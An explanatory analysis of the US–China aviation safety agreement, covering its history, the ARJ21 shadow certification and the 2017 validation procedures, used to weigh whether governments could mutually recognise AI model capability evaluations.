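# The US–China Bilateral Aviation Safety Agreement as a template for mutual recognition of AI model evaluations

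## Aircraft certificates, model evaluations and what recognition means

Under the US–China Bilateral Aviation Safety Agreement, the United States and China accept each other's judgments that aircraft are safe. The two governments signed its founding text, the *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety* (the 2005 Agreement), in Washington on October 20, 2005. They made their civil aviation regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), responsible for carrying it out. In 2017, the regulators agreed on the working rules, the *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (the 2017 Procedures).

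Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem of whose tests to trust. Companies in both countries build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, and each government has an interest in knowing what the other country's models can do. One way to find out would be to copy aviation and accept the other country's test results. Judging that idea requires knowing what a regulator accepts when it accepts a foreign certificate, and what a test of an AI model produces.

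### How an airliner gets its approval

An airliner needs three certificates. The type certificate approves the design, the production certificate allows the manufacturer to build to that design, and the airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly. The type certificate matters most here because it establishes the safety of the design once for every aircraft built to it.

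Approval starts from written standards. In the United States, the airworthiness standards for large airliners are in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the rules for obtaining a certificate are in Part 21, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. China's regulations use the same numbering. Paragraph 1.7 of the 2017 Procedures lists each side's main rules, and every American part number on the list also appears on the Chinese side, which adds only Part 37. The shared numbering makes the two sets of rules much easier to compare, though it does not guarantee that their content matches.

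The FAA's public guide, *How it Works* (2026), divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the FAA and applies. The FAA then settles the "certification basis", the exact set of rules that the design must meet. Under § 21.17 these are normally the rules in force on the application date, and an application for a large transport aircraft stays valid for five years. If the existing rules do not adequately cover a novel feature of the design, the FAA writes special conditions for it (§ 21.16). Next the manufacturer drafts certification plans, which set out the test, analysis, inspection or simulation that will show compliance with each rule, and the FAA judges whether those methods are technically sound.

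The most demanding testing begins only after that. The manufacturer runs ground and flight tests and hands over the data, while FAA staff inspect the prototypes and oversee the flights. The manufacturer must also let the FAA carry out any inspection or test it needs to determine compliance (§ 21.33). The FAA estimates that certifying a wholly new aircraft type takes five to nine years.

Before issuing a type certificate, the FAA must reach two conclusions under § 21.21. The first is that the design meets the applicable requirements, or makes up for any shortfall with something that gives an equivalent level of safety. The second is that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Regulators call such a conclusion a finding. The FAA and CAAC define a finding (1.13.28) as a determination, reached through review, investigation, inspection, test or analysis, that a product does or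 does not comply with a standard. A type certificate is based on many findings, and one country can accept these findings from another.

US law allows the FAA to delegate some of its certification work to qualified outside people and organizations, including manufacturers' employees, under its supervision. The FAA says it has never let companies certify themselves and that delegation gives it access to more expertise. A foreign regulator that relies on the FAA therefore also relies on these delegates.

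### Country of design and country of registry

The Chicago Convention (1944), the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), gives an aircraft the nationality of the state where it is registered, and an aircraft can have only one nationality at a time (Articles 17 and 18). That state, called the State of Registry, must either issue the airworthiness certificate for any of its aircraft that fly internationally or declare another state's certificate valid (Article 31).

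The country of design, or State of Design, is the state with authority over the organization responsible for the aircraft's design. For a Boeing jet that a Chinese airline owns and registers at home, the United States is the country of design and China is the country of registry. The country of design grants the original type certificate, and its duties continue after the aircraft enters service. When a fault is found, it often issues an airworthiness directive, a mandatory order to inspect or repair. According to a working paper for the ICAO Assembly, the country of registry cannot carry out its own duties unless it can rely on receiving that information.

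Article 33 of the Convention requires other states to recognize an airworthiness certificate from an aircraft's country of registry as valid, provided that the requirements behind it are at least equal to the minimum standards that ICAO adopts under Article 37. The rule's main use is for visiting aircraft. When an American airline flies its own jet to Shanghai, China accepts the American certificate and does not inspect the design. The introductory text of Annex 8, ICAO's set of airworthiness standards, describes them as the minimum basis for recognizing certificates for flights "into or over" another state's territory.

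When the same jet is sold to a Chinese airline, China becomes its country of registry, and the duty under Article 31 passes to the CAAC. The CAAC must vouch for the aircraft, so it needs reason to believe that the design is safe by Chinese standards.

Without some agreement, the obvious way to get those grounds is to repeat the work. The FAA (1982) wrote in an advisory circular on the earlier generation of bilateral airworthiness agreements that manufacturers could face repeated certification testing and analysis for each importing country, with no credit for what they had already done at home. An agreement changes this in American law. Under § 21.29, the FAA may issue a type certificate for an imported product if the country of design certifies that it has examined and tested the product and found that it meets the applicable requirements. The applicant must also supply technical data and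 present the manuals and markings in English. This route is open only to products from countries that have an agreement with the United States for accepting them. Manufacturers from other countries would have to use the ordinary route under § 21.21, in which the FAA makes the findings itself.

In the 2017 Procedures, the certificating authority is the regulator of the country of design, and the validating authority is the regulator of the importing country. Validation is the process by which the validating authority approves a design that the certificating authority has approved (1.13.12, 1.13.64 and 1.13.65). The FAA is the certificating authority for a Boeing aircraft, and the CAAC is the certificating authority for one from Comac, China's state-owned airliner manufacturer.

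Validation ends with the importing regulator issuing an approval in its own name and under its own law. Even when the CAAC relies most heavily on the foreign regulator's work, it still decides whether a foreign design may join the Chinese fleet. Under the agreement, it does not have to reproduce all the evidence behind that decision, and how much it may still check depends on the kind of product and the risk involved.

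### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a test, with a stated method and result, of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers test their own models, and government institutes and independent groups also run evaluations.

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model can break into computer systems without human help. An evaluator prepares 40 tasks, each a small practice network with a deliberate weakness and a hidden file. The model attempts each task five times, for a total of 200 runs, and a run succeeds if the model retrieves the file. If 84 runs succeed, the score is 42 percent, which is below the 50 percent threshold the evaluator set in advance. Above that threshold, the government would want stronger safeguards before the model's release.

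In aviation terms, the 42 percent is test data and "below the threshold" is the finding, and neither is an approval. An airliner cannot legally enter ordinary service without a type certificate, whereas an evaluation has only the consequences that a law, a contract or a company's policy attaches to it. Two governments might therefore accept the same score and still disagree about what should follow, if one set its threshold at 50 percent and the other at 40.

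The score also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. During a test, a model works inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation is the wider effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, better tools or extra training. Suppose a second evaluator runs the same model on the same 40 tasks with a better harness, and 116 of 200 runs succeed. The score is now 58 percent and the finding is reversed, though neither evaluator miscounted. Anyone who accepts a finding from abroad is also accepting the evaluator's level of effort, so the score alone is of little use to them.

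### Four arrangements

Two countries that care about the same AI models could organize testing in several ways, and it is easy to confuse these arrangements when discussing "cooperation on AI testing."

Unilateral testing means that each country tests whatever models it can reach, by its own methods, and draws its own conclusions. It requires access to the models but no agreement between the countries. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders can test the model only through whatever service the developer offers them. Testing is still unilateral if Beijing sends Washington a test report and Washington runs all its own tests anyway. The aviation equivalent is an importing country's regulator reviewing an aircraft's design all over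 again, starting from the drawings.

In joint testing, evaluators from both countries test the same model, either together or separately under a shared plan. Each side can see how the score was produced, so neither has to rely on the other's report. However, one side has to give the other some access to a model, and both learn what the test tasks are. Those tasks may themselves be sensitive, since a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains a fair amount of information about how to do it. Aviation has a practice that looks similar, called concurrent certification, in which a manufacturer asks the importing regulator to validate a design while the home regulator is still certifying it (1.13.16). The two regulators then work on the same aircraft at the same time but keep their separate roles.

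Mutual recognition of results means that each side accepts the other's findings as if it had made them itself, within an agreed scope. Under paragraph 1.3.1 of the 2017 Procedures, a finding by one regulator has "the same validity as if it were made by the other Authority", provided that the first regulator made it in accordance with the other's laws and regulations as well as the procedures themselves. So when a Boeing aircraft goes to China, the FAA can make findings of compliance with Chinese requirements, and the CAAC accepts those findings as its own. If the two disagree about what a Chinese rule means, the Chinese interpretation prevails (1.8.1).

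Under the same arrangement for AI, an American evaluator would test an American model against China's threshold, and a Chinese evaluator would test a Chinese model against the US threshold. The two governments would not need identical standards, but each would need to write its standards clearly enough for foreign evaluators to apply.

Under mutual recognition of the body that produces the results, each country judges whether the other's institution has competent staff, sound methods and independent conclusions. If satisfied, it agrees in advance to accept that institution's findings.

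A country can recognize an evaluation result without recognizing the institution that produced it. Washington could accept a single Chinese report on a single model, because it came with the complete record of the runs and American staff could repeat a sample, without committing to accept the next report. Recognizing the institution is a standing commitment. It saves far more work, but a bad finding then does more damage because it casts doubt on everything else the institution has produced.

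Before the FAA and CAAC could promise to accept each other's findings, they had to determine that their certification systems were "sufficiently equivalent or compatible in structure and performance" (1.1). The recognition extends to the people to whom each regulator delegates work (1.3.3). Each regulator must also report significant changes, including changes to key personnel, technical training and the kinds of organization that receive delegated functions (1.4.1). Nobody could learn these facts about an institution from a test report on one aircraft.

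It is unclear whether the United States and China could accept each other's model evaluations, as the FAA and CAAC agreed to accept each other's findings, or whether this would be easier than testing models together. Recognition would let each country keep its models and test tasks at home, but it would also require each government to rely on work that its own people had not observed, about systems that it may regard as a threat.

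## How the two regulators came to accept each other's findings

The FAA began training Chinese airworthiness officials in 1982, and in 2017 it opened its validation process to every type of Chinese-designed aircraft. Between those years, American inspectors oversaw airliner production in Shanghai, the two regulators tried out recognition on a small turboprop, and FAA staff watched the CAAC certify a jet. The 2005 Agreement came 23 years after the training began, and it did not oblige either regulator to accept any of the other's findings. The procedures that created that obligation came 12 years later.

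### American training and Chinese reform

The People's Republic set up the CAAC in 1949 both to manage civil aviation and to fly the passengers. *Celebrating a History of Excellence*, by the FAA's historian Theresa Kraus (2010), traces the CAAC's turn towards American methods to 1982, when the head of the FAA invited a CAAC delegation to learn how his staff judged airworthiness. The delegation took a five-week immersion course. The FAA then offered paid help with setting up Chinese airworthiness regulations, and the Chinese side proposed signing an umbrella agreement first and settling the details later. The book is an official celebration of the relationship and warm in tone, but it also describes the points at which cooperation nearly broke down.

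In 1984, the CAAC's director general, Hu Yizhou, confirmed to the FAA that his agency would take on regulatory duties like the FAA's, including airworthiness. The two regulators signed a five-year memorandum of agreement on March 14, 1986, and extended it indefinitely in 1994. They added an annex for each new project. The first covered FAA inspections of the MD-80, an American airliner being built at a McDonnell Douglas joint facility in Shanghai, and the second, in 1987, covered airworthiness training. Others covered air traffic control and flight simulators. The memorandum organized American help for China, and none of these annexes had the FAA accept a Chinese finding.

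China was reforming the CAAC at the same time. Between 1987 and 1991 the agency gave up day-to-day control of its airlines and became mainly a regulator, which Kraus describes as "modeled after the FAA." It now set technical standards, licensed airlines and monitored safety. This separation mattered for recognition because a foreign regulator has less reason to trust safety findings from an agency that also runs the airlines. A joint review in 1997 concluded that the CAAC met international standards for safety oversight but would need more resources to keep up with the growth of Chinese aviation.

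The two regulators' rules are also similar. A table in the 2017 Procedures (Appendix C) matches their standards, which are numbered alike, for each type of product. The only exceptions are gliders, airships and very light airplanes, for which the CAAC uses advisory circulars instead of a numbered part. Both regulators also issue airworthiness directives, special conditions and technical standard orders (minimum performance standards for equipment) under the same names.

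The CAAC's rules are not an exact copy of the FAA's. The CAAC's definition of "article" includes software, while the FAA's includes manufacturing processes (1.13.11), and the two regulators distinguish new from used aircraft differently (1.13.38). Even where the rules match, Chinese and American engineers might reach different findings about the same wing.

### The 1991 agreement and the Y-12

The first agreement on recognition was the Bilateral Airworthiness Agreement of October 8, 1991, which the regulators put into practice through a Schedule of Implementation Procedures. Huang (黄, 2019) explains in *中美《适航实施程序》解读*, an analysis of the 2017 Procedures for a Chinese maintenance journal, that the FAA offered such agreements only to countries that had aircraft or parts to sell to the United States and also wanted to buy American ones. Countries that only bought American products got simpler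 working procedures.

Under the 1991 terms, China accepted almost every category of American product, while the United States accepted no Chinese designs. In exchange, the United States promised to recognize the CAAC's design approvals once the FAA confirmed that the Chinese airworthiness system resembled its own and could produce equivalent results. The promise had no deadline, and the FAA alone would decide when China had met the condition.

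The first test was the Harbin Y-12, a 19-seat turboprop. In September 1992, Kraus writes, its manufacturer and the CAAC applied for certification under Part 23, the American standard for small airplanes. The application led the manufacturer to modify the existing version, the Y-12 II, to meet American requirements. The FAA certified the modified version, the Y-12 IV, on March 25, 1995, according to *Harbin Y12 IV*, a report by the New Zealand CAA, which later reviewed the aircraft. FlightGlobal's *FAA breaks new ground with Y-12 approval* describes the certificate as the FAA's first for an aircraft both designed and produced in China.

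The FAA and CAAC had dated their revised schedule March 23, 1995, two days earlier (10.2). The timing suggests that they widened the agreement with the Y-12 in mind. The conditional promise of 1991 took effect only when there was a particular aircraft to examine, and the new scope roughly matched that aircraft. Until 2017, according to Huang, the United States recognized Chinese approvals only for airplanes of up to 5,670 kilograms, the somewhat heavier commuter category, and five classes of equipment.

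Recognition worked within those limits. The FAA later certified two more versions of the Y-12, the second in February 2016, as the manufacturer announced in AVIC's *Chinese civil aircraft Y12F succeeded with FAA TC* (2016). But a type certificate was not enough for US airline service. In 1995 the Y-12 IV lacked the collision-avoidance system and flight recorders that US airlines had to carry, FlightGlobal reported after the approval.

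American manufacturers also had to go through a review under the old agreement, even though China had accepted American products in principle since 1991. The FAA's *People's Republic of China* (2010), a guide for exporters, describes the CAAC's process for a new American type. A Chinese project team took the FAA's certification basis, added Chinese requirements and special conditions, and reviewed the engineering in the United States in meetings with the manufacturer and FAA staff. The team could also ask to examine the manufacturer's quality system. The CAAC then inspected each aircraft before issuing its Chinese airworthiness certificate.

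### Article III, step by step

The 2005 Agreement replaced this narrow arrangement with a much broader one. It followed a change in FAA policy after 1996, when the agency stopped signing agreements limited to airworthiness and began using a single safety agreement to which regulators could add procedures for different fields. The preamble to the 2005 Agreement lists the cost of repeated testing as one reason for it.

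In Article I, the two governments agree to "facilitate acceptance" of each other's approvals. This wording is weak and leaves the decision to accept for later. The article covers aircraft and their components, environmental testing, flight simulators, maintenance facilities, crew members, training establishments and flight operations.

Article III sets out how the regulators move from that aim to accepting each other's findings. To begin, Paragraph A requires them to carry out technical assessments and develop an understanding of each other's standards and systems in six areas, the first of which is airworthiness approval.

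In the second step, under paragraph B, the FAA and CAAC must agree that their "standards, rules, practices, procedures, and systems" in one of those areas are "sufficiently equivalent or compatible" for one to accept findings that the other makes on its behalf. Their systems need not be identical, but similar rules alone are not enough, because practices and systems include how inspectors work and who supervises them. Either regulator can hold up the process by not agreeing.

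The regulators write implementation procedures for an area only after judging that their practices in it are compatible, and the procedures apply to that area alone. A judgment that the two countries certify aircraft in compatible ways therefore does not oblige them to accept each other's pilot training. Paragraph C requires the procedures to include definitions, scope, and provisions for accepting the other side's inspections and certifications, for accountability, for technical assistance, for periodic evaluation, and for amending or ending the arrangement.

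Article III sets no deadline for any of these steps. Under Article IV, regulators who disagree about what the text means must consult each other, with no outside arbiter. Article V lets either government end the whole agreement on 60 days' written notice, which also ends every set of procedures under it. The regulators can also end a single set of procedures without ending the others.

This structure lets two governments sign an agreement when relations are good without committing their regulators to a conclusion about safety. But the agreement may then have no practical effect for years, and this one had little until 2017.

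### The ARJ21 and the shadow certification

The deciding case was the ARJ21, a Comac regional jet with up to 90 seats. The FAA did not yet recognize Chinese approvals of transport-category aircraft, the class that includes the ARJ21 and all large airliners. Huang writes that under the old agreement, China could gain recognition in each new category only after the FAA had successfully shadowed a first project.

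In a shadow certification, the FAA observes a foreign regulator applying its own rules to a product from its own country, to decide whether the FAA can enter into a bilateral agreement with that regulator. The FAA's (2018) answers to frequently asked questions about the 2017 Procedures describe this as a "more passive role" than the one it takes in a full technical validation, the most thorough review that an importing regulator gives a foreign design. A full technical validation involves the FAA directly in reviewing a specific product and aims at an American design approval.

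Validation and shadow certification can involve much the same daily work. In either process, FAA engineers might attend a flight test of a Chinese jet's stall behavior. In a validation, they check whether the jet meets the American rule. A shadow certification instead assesses whether the Chinese engineers ran the right test, understood the data and would have rejected a bad result, so the Chinese regulator could fail even if the jet flew perfectly.

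The FAA's involvement with the ARJ21 started as teaching. In 2006 the US Trade and Development Agency, which funds projects that help American exporters, approved $1.689 million for four aviation projects in China, including one to help the CAAC oversee the jet's certification. In March 2007 the FAA posted certification staff to Shanghai and Beijing. When the Shanghai office opened, the head of the FAA's certification service said the office would initially support the CAAC's efforts to meet safety standards and gain approval for the ARJ21, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA opens China office to foster cooperation*.

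Kraus counts only five American specialists on the team. Three worked in Shanghai (a test pilot, an electrical engineer and a mechanical engineer), and two in Beijing covered manufacturing and structures. They observed tests, commented on test plans, trained their Chinese colleagues on the job and wrote a technical readiness report to help FAA managers decide whether to extend recognition. In September 2008 the FAA reorganized the branch and reassigned them, leaving the Shanghai office empty until February 2009.

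A legal dispute made matters worse. In 2008 the US Departments of State and Justice began requiring a stricter liability clause in every FAA technical assistance agreement, under which the country receiving help had to defend and indemnify the US government against claims arising from it. The CAAC objected to applying this clause to all of its projects with the FAA. It said that amending the 1986 memorandum would require approval from the Foreign Ministry and the State Council, China's cabinet, and that getting this approval could take several years. China had also just moved the CAAC into a new Ministry of Transport, and the FAA was waiting for confirmation that the CAAC could still sign international agreements. In July 2009 the FAA canceled a training workshop for Chinese aviation executives, and Kraus writes that almost 25 years of cooperation "seemed at risk."

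The lawyers got around the liability clause by changing the FAA's role from assistance to evaluation, which would not need such a clause. In 2009 the regulators signed Annex 10 to the memorandum, which authorized the FAA to review the process that the CAAC was using to certify the ARJ21. The FAA's staff had previously mentored the Chinese certification team. The regulators settled the wording of the liability clause in May 2010, in an annex about temporary staff assignments.

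The shadow certification began in 2010. CAAC issued the ARJ21's Chinese type certificate in December 2014, and the shadowing ended a few weeks or months later without an endorsement. Govindasamy and Miller reported for Reuters in 2015 that the shadowing had ended early that year and that technical and bureaucratic issues had caused tension between the regulators during 2014. Huang gives 2014 as the last year and says the review produced no direct positive result.

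People close to Comac told Reuters that the FAA had dragged its feet, partly for political and economic reasons. One of them said that the CAAC had wanted to learn from the Americans but found them too rigid, and that each delay further embarrassed the Chinese side. But a CAAC official and people close to the FAA said the two regulators were still working on the outstanding issues as a "top priority."

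In a statement, the FAA disputed the premise that the ARJ21 had failed to get an American certificate. It said it had never intended to certify this version of the jet under the shadow process, and that Comac planned a derivative model to meet FAA standards. It also described its working relationship with the CAAC as good.

The FAA's statement is consistent with Annex 10, which covered the CAAC's process and not the aircraft. But it leaves out China's hope for an American endorsement of its ability to certify airliners. According to Huang, after the shadowing ended, the CAAC set up one working group for the issues left over from it and another for the negotiations, and kept pressing the FAA to widen the scope of recognition.

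The allegation of political delay rests on anonymous sources close to the manufacturer, who had an interest in blaming someone else. Neither Huang nor the Reuters reporters identify the technical issues, so an outsider cannot tell whether the FAA was obstructive or the CAAC unready. This is a weakness of shadow certification, because the observer has diplomatic reasons to keep its assessment of a fellow regulator private and cannot easily refute a charge of bad faith without publishing it. An American institute observing a Chinese evaluation of an AI model, or a Chinese institute observing an American one, would face the same difficulty.

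Comac went ahead with the ARJ21 without American approval. It had nearly 350 orders, mostly from Chinese airlines and leasing companies, and the aircraft could fly in China and in the Asian, African and South American countries that recognized the CAAC's certificate.

### Why the procedures took 12 years

Several overlapping causes contributed to the delay between 2005 and 2017. The liability dispute and the CAAC's reorganization explain part of it, mostly between 2008 and 2010. They interrupted assistance and left the FAA with almost no certification staff in China, but the regulators resolved both problems before the shadow certification had properly started.

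The state of the Chinese industry explains much more of the delay. Negotiations on the new procedures opened in 2007, according to Huang, and the CAAC mainly wanted to add transport aircraft to their scope. The FAA wanted to see the CAAC certify one, and the ARJ21 was the first passenger jet China had designed and brought to that stage. It received its Chinese certificate more than nine years after the two countries signed the agreement in 2005. An assessment that depended on watching this certification could not have finished much sooner.

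American manufacturers had little reason to press for a quick result, because the 1995 schedule already let them sell almost everything to China and stayed in force until the new procedures replaced it. The delay mainly hurt Comac and Chinese parts makers. This is an inference from the terms of the two agreements, but it would help explain why the framework went unused for so long after both governments had signed it.

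A change of method at the FAA apparently ended the delay. The shadow certification had not produced an endorsement, and Huang does not describe a second attempt. As part of a reform of its certification service that began in 2009, the FAA agreed to drop shadowing as the condition for entry and accept applications for any category of Chinese product. It would judge the CAAC's work through each application. By Huang's account, the American check remained but came later and under another name.

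The official account is different. The FAA (2018) says that a joint, multi-year review of the certification system preceded the agreement. In the 2017 Procedures, the regulators made the determination of equivalence that Article III requires (1.1). But the FAA defines the purpose of a shadow certification as finding out whether it can enter into an agreement, and it entered into this one after a shadow certification had ended without success.

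Both accounts can be true, because the determination in paragraph 1.1 is narrower than it looks. The regulators found their systems compatible enough "to support these Implementation Procedures," which allow the importing regulator to examine the first product of each kind in full. The CAAC could meet that standard even if it was not yet ready for the FAA to accept its airliner findings unchecked. The regulators wrote rules that could operate with limited trust and let it grow, although Article III had appeared to make trust a condition of writing them.

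### What changed in 2017

The 2017 Procedures took effect on October 17, 2017, and the regulators announced them ten days later. AIN's *U.S., China Take Step Forward in Cert Cooperation* (2017) presented this as the fulfillment of the 2005 commitment. The largest change for Chinese manufacturers was that they could apply for American validation of transport aircraft, helicopters, engines and propellers, all of which became eligible for the first time. They no longer had to wait for the FAA to approve the CAAC's competence in their category.

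The American side gained less, because American products had been eligible all along. Huang lists easier trade in used aircraft and rebuilt engines, and time limits for the steps of a validation. Huang also expected faster imports of American products to put pressure on Chinese suppliers in their home market.

Aircraft parts show a drawback of equal terms. Many companies make replacement parts for aircraft they did not design, under a parts manufacturer approval. China had long accepted these parts from American companies, but the United States had accepted none from China. A column in Aviation Maintenance Magazine that strongly criticizes the deal reports that the CAAC asked for acceptance in both directions. FAA executives told the magazine that they had examined a sample of Chinese approvals and were not comfortable with how the CAAC had granted them.

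The FAA therefore agreed to accept only some Chinese parts. For example, if a part is for an aircraft from outside the exporting country and its maker has proved the design by its own tests and calculations, the other regulator accepts it only if a failure would have little or no effect on safety. Because the terms had to be reciprocal, the same limit now applied to American parts, and some that Chinese airlines had been buying for years could no longer be sold in China. The executives said that neither regulator had found a safety problem with them. If this single and partisan account is right, the demand for equal terms limited recognition on both sides to what the FAA would accept from the CAAC. If two governments insisted on equal terms for model evaluations, each could likewise end up accepting only the kinds of findings that the less trusted evaluator was trusted to make.

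Other parts of the change were more symbolic. The two regulators now had formally equal standing across all categories, which the CAAC had sought for years. Huang calls this an honor for the CAAC, but notes that exporting an aircraft such as the C919, Comac's larger airliner, was no less technically difficult than before. The agreement let Comac submit an application, though the aircraft would still have to pass.

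Equal rules did not lead to equal treatment, because the depth of a review depends partly on how much the importing regulator trusts the other. Huang expected China to review American designs lightly and the FAA to keep examining Chinese designs closely for a considerable time. The FAA keeps a list, *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building*, of subjects on which it is not yet ready to rely on the CAAC, and the CAAC keeps its own list.

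## How the 2017 Procedures decide what is checked again

Under paragraph 1.3.1 of the 2017 Procedures, a finding that one regulator makes under the other's rules has "the same validity" as the other's own. On its own, that principle would leave the validating authority, the importing country's regulator, with nothing to check. The FAA and CAAC also promised to end duplicated work and to stop reserving findings for the importing side's own engineers (1.3.2). Huang describes the procedures as a way to help the importing side simplify its review. But in 2017 the FAA had little experience validating Chinese aircraft beyond the Y-12 turboprop, and it was not ready to accept a Chinese airliner without checking it.

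The 2017 Procedures set several levels of review. For some approvals the validating authority does nothing, and for others it only processes paperwork. Where it has more reason for concern, its engineers examine selected subjects or, at the highest level, any subject they choose. The level depends on the design and on how much experience the validating authority has with similar products from the other country (3.4.1).

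### Four grades of review

The lightest grade is acceptance. An approval by the certificating authority, the regulator of the country of design, takes effect in the other country without an application or a new certificate (3.3). If Boeing moves a bracket in the 737 and the FAA approves this as a minor change, the change becomes part of the design that China accepts, without CAAC involvement. Acceptance also covers design data for repairs, certain replacement parts and minor changes to approved equipment. It covers some major changes by the company that holds the design approval, as long as no safety element applies and neither regulator has to issue or revise a certificate. It does not cover repairs to any area of an aircraft that is under an airworthiness directive, unless the importing country's directive allows them (3.3.3.1).

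Under streamlined validation, the validating authority issues a certificate without a technical review (3.1.8.2). A typical candidate is a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing design, often by a company other than the original manufacturer. The validating authority's staff confirm that the application is complete, then rely on the certificating authority's written statement that the modification complies with the importing country's rules (3.5.4.3). The certificating authority must finish its own work before it applies (3.5.4.2).

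In a limited technical validation, the validating authority's engineers examine only the subjects in the design that the safety elements cover (3.5.5.4). If the safety elements apply only to a jet's new braking system, the engineers may examine the brakes but not the wing.

A full technical validation has no such boundary. The validating authority uses it both to approve the product and to find the subjects on which it should keep checking the other regulator (3.1.8.3). The FAA and CAAC considered it ideal to run this review while the certificating authority is still certifying the product. Unlike a shadow certification, it ends in an approval. The certificating authority still makes most of the findings. The validating authority relies on the certificating authority "to the maximum extent possible" and issues its own certificate only after the certificating authority has certified compliance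 with the importing country's rules (3.5.5.4 and 3.5.6).

The certificating authority works out the grade by asking up to three questions (3.1.9 and 3.4.2):

1. Does the approval qualify for acceptance? If it does, nobody applies for anything.
2. Has the certificating authority sent the validating authority a product of this kind before? If it has not, the validating authority may carry out a full technical validation.
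3. Does any safety element apply? If one does, the validating authority carries out a limited technical validation. If none does, the validation is streamlined.

How much is checked again depends largely on what counts as a product "of this kind." In its 2018 answers to frequently asked questions, the FAA interprets the phrase as covering a whole product category. Under that reading, the first Chinese transport aircraft submitted to the FAA could get a full validation and the second only a limited one, even if the second was an entirely new design from a different company.

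The company applying for validation first reviews the safety elements, then agrees with its own regulator on which of them apply. The first classification therefore comes from the side with an interest in a light review, since a lenient classification helps a home manufacturer. The validating authority can dispute the classification. If staff cannot settle the dispute, it goes to the managers of the local offices, then to division directors, then to the two heads of aircraft certification (1.8.2), with no review by anyone outside the two regulators.

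The validating authority must confirm receipt of an application within 10 working days. Within 30 working days of receipt, it must say whether it agrees with the grade and ask for any missing information (3.5.2). It has 15 working days from receiving a complete package to tell the applicant about fees. For a streamlined validation, it must issue the certificate within 35 working days after it acknowledges a complete application and payment is confirmed (3.5.4.5).

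The regulators set no deadline for either kind of technical validation. The FAA says only that the length of these validations will vary with the scope and depth of the review. The time limits therefore apply only where a regulator has least to do, and a manufacturer with a new airliner has no date to hold the foreign regulator to. The regulators agreed to track how long each step takes and review the figures periodically (1.6.2.3), so a slow validating authority's delays would be recorded, but they would not breach the Procedures.

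### The 15 safety elements

The safety elements (3.5.3.3) are the 15 criteria that trigger a technical review and limit what it may cover. The procedures list them from (a) to (o) without grouping them, but they fall into five types.

| Reason for looking again | Safety elements |
|---|---|
| The design or its use is new | A significant design change (b); a known technology in a new role (c); an unconventional use of the product (d); a change that may increase noise or emissions (l) |
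| The rules leave room for judgment | A new interpretation of a rule, or a new method of showing compliance (f); a new rule in the importing country (g); an exemption (h); a finding that an alternative gives an equivalent level of safety (i); special conditions (j); a substantive difference between the two countries' rules (k) |
| A regulator knows of a danger | A potential unsafe condition (e); an older version of a rule that leaves a documented hazard (m); a problem with similar products in service (n) |
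| The subject is hard to judge for any product of its class | Special emphasis items (a) |
| The importing regulator does not yet rely on the other's findings | The confidence-building list (o) |

Fourteen of these would be reasonable even between regulators that trusted each other completely. Only the confidence-building list reflects one regulator's doubts about the other. Suppose the FAA writes special conditions for an unusual battery on a Boeing jet because its existing rules do not cover the feature. The CAAC may then examine the battery without suspecting the FAA of careless work, since Chinese engineers could reasonably have written different conditions.

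Three of the elements depend on lists that the validating authority must write in advance: special emphasis items, differences between the two countries' rules, and confidence-building subjects. If the authority has not written a list, it cannot use the corresponding element. This prevents it from raising a general concern for the first time after a competitor's aircraft has been submitted. The other 12 elements have no such lists, and the FAA concedes that they involve "varying levels of subjectivity."

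Some of the lists are unfinished. The index in the FAA's *Obtaining Certification Approval from China* marks the American list of rule differences for small airplanes as pending. Until the FAA produces that list, it cannot open a limited review of a small Chinese airplane on the ground that the two countries' rules differ. The CAAC's own list includes a requirement for maintenance instructions in Chinese. According to a note on the same page as the index, the CAAC accepts instructions in English for now and is to clarify the point in a later revision. The two regulators had already agreed to exchange all their information in English (1.3.5), so a list can still include a requirement on a point the agreement has already settled.

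### The work plan

A safety element opens a subject to review, and the validating authority decides how far the review goes in a work plan. The plan fixes the scope of the review (which subjects) and its depth (how much of each subject, and in what detail). The authority's engineers draft the plan from the application and refine it in meetings with the manufacturer and the certificating authority. Those meetings are only for understanding the design. The engineers cannot read a test plan or attend a test until their own managers have added that work to the work plan (3.5.5.2).

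In a limited validation, the engineers must also justify each compliance document they want to read, such as a test report. Acceptable reasons include a subject on the confidence-building list, a new method of showing compliance and an accident involving a similar design (3.5.5.3). If they find the document acceptable, the validating authority must confirm that in writing.

The validating authority (VA) sends its finished plan to the certificating authority before validation begins. Any later change needs approval from the same level of management that approved the original, and in a limited validation any addition also needs a safety element to support it. Under paragraph 3.5.5.6(e), the certificating authority "will hold the VA accountable" for staying within the plan. If FAA engineers reviewing the brakes of a Chinese jet ask about its fuel tanks, the CAAC can refuse to answer until the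 FAA amends the plan and explains why.

This gives the regulator under review an unusual but limited power over its reviewer. According to the FAA (2018), the validating authority approves and manages the work plan, and disagreements about it go through the same chain of managers as any other dispute. The plan can therefore stop an engineer from reviewing more than was agreed, but it would do much less to stop a head of certification, who could approve a wider review.

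The regulators also agreed that their reliance on each other should build up from one project to the next. Once the validating authority has accepted a method of compliance from the other regulator on any project, both sides expect it to accept that method again, unless the assumptions behind the method no longer apply, the subject is on the confidence-building list or the method has since proved insufficient (3.5.5.3). Once the certificating authority has shown that it can make a certain kind of finding, the validating authority should keep relying on it for findings of that kind (3.5.5.4).

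### How a subject joins or leaves the confidence-building list

Each regulator had 60 days after the signing to give the other its first list of subjects on which it wanted more confidence. An entry may name a rule, a design feature or a technology, and its justification must be either a lack of validation experience or objective evidence, from earlier validations or from aircraft in service, that the subject needs more work (3.5.3.3(o)).

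The regulators expected the lists to shrink as experience grew. To have a subject removed, the certificating authority must collect objective evidence of "a steady trend of infrequent gaps" in its findings. A gap is presumably a case in which it found compliance but the validating authority checked and disagreed. To add a subject, the validating authority must present evidence that such gaps are becoming more common. A change takes effect after 30 days and applies only to new applications, so a company halfway through a validation does not face new questions as a result.

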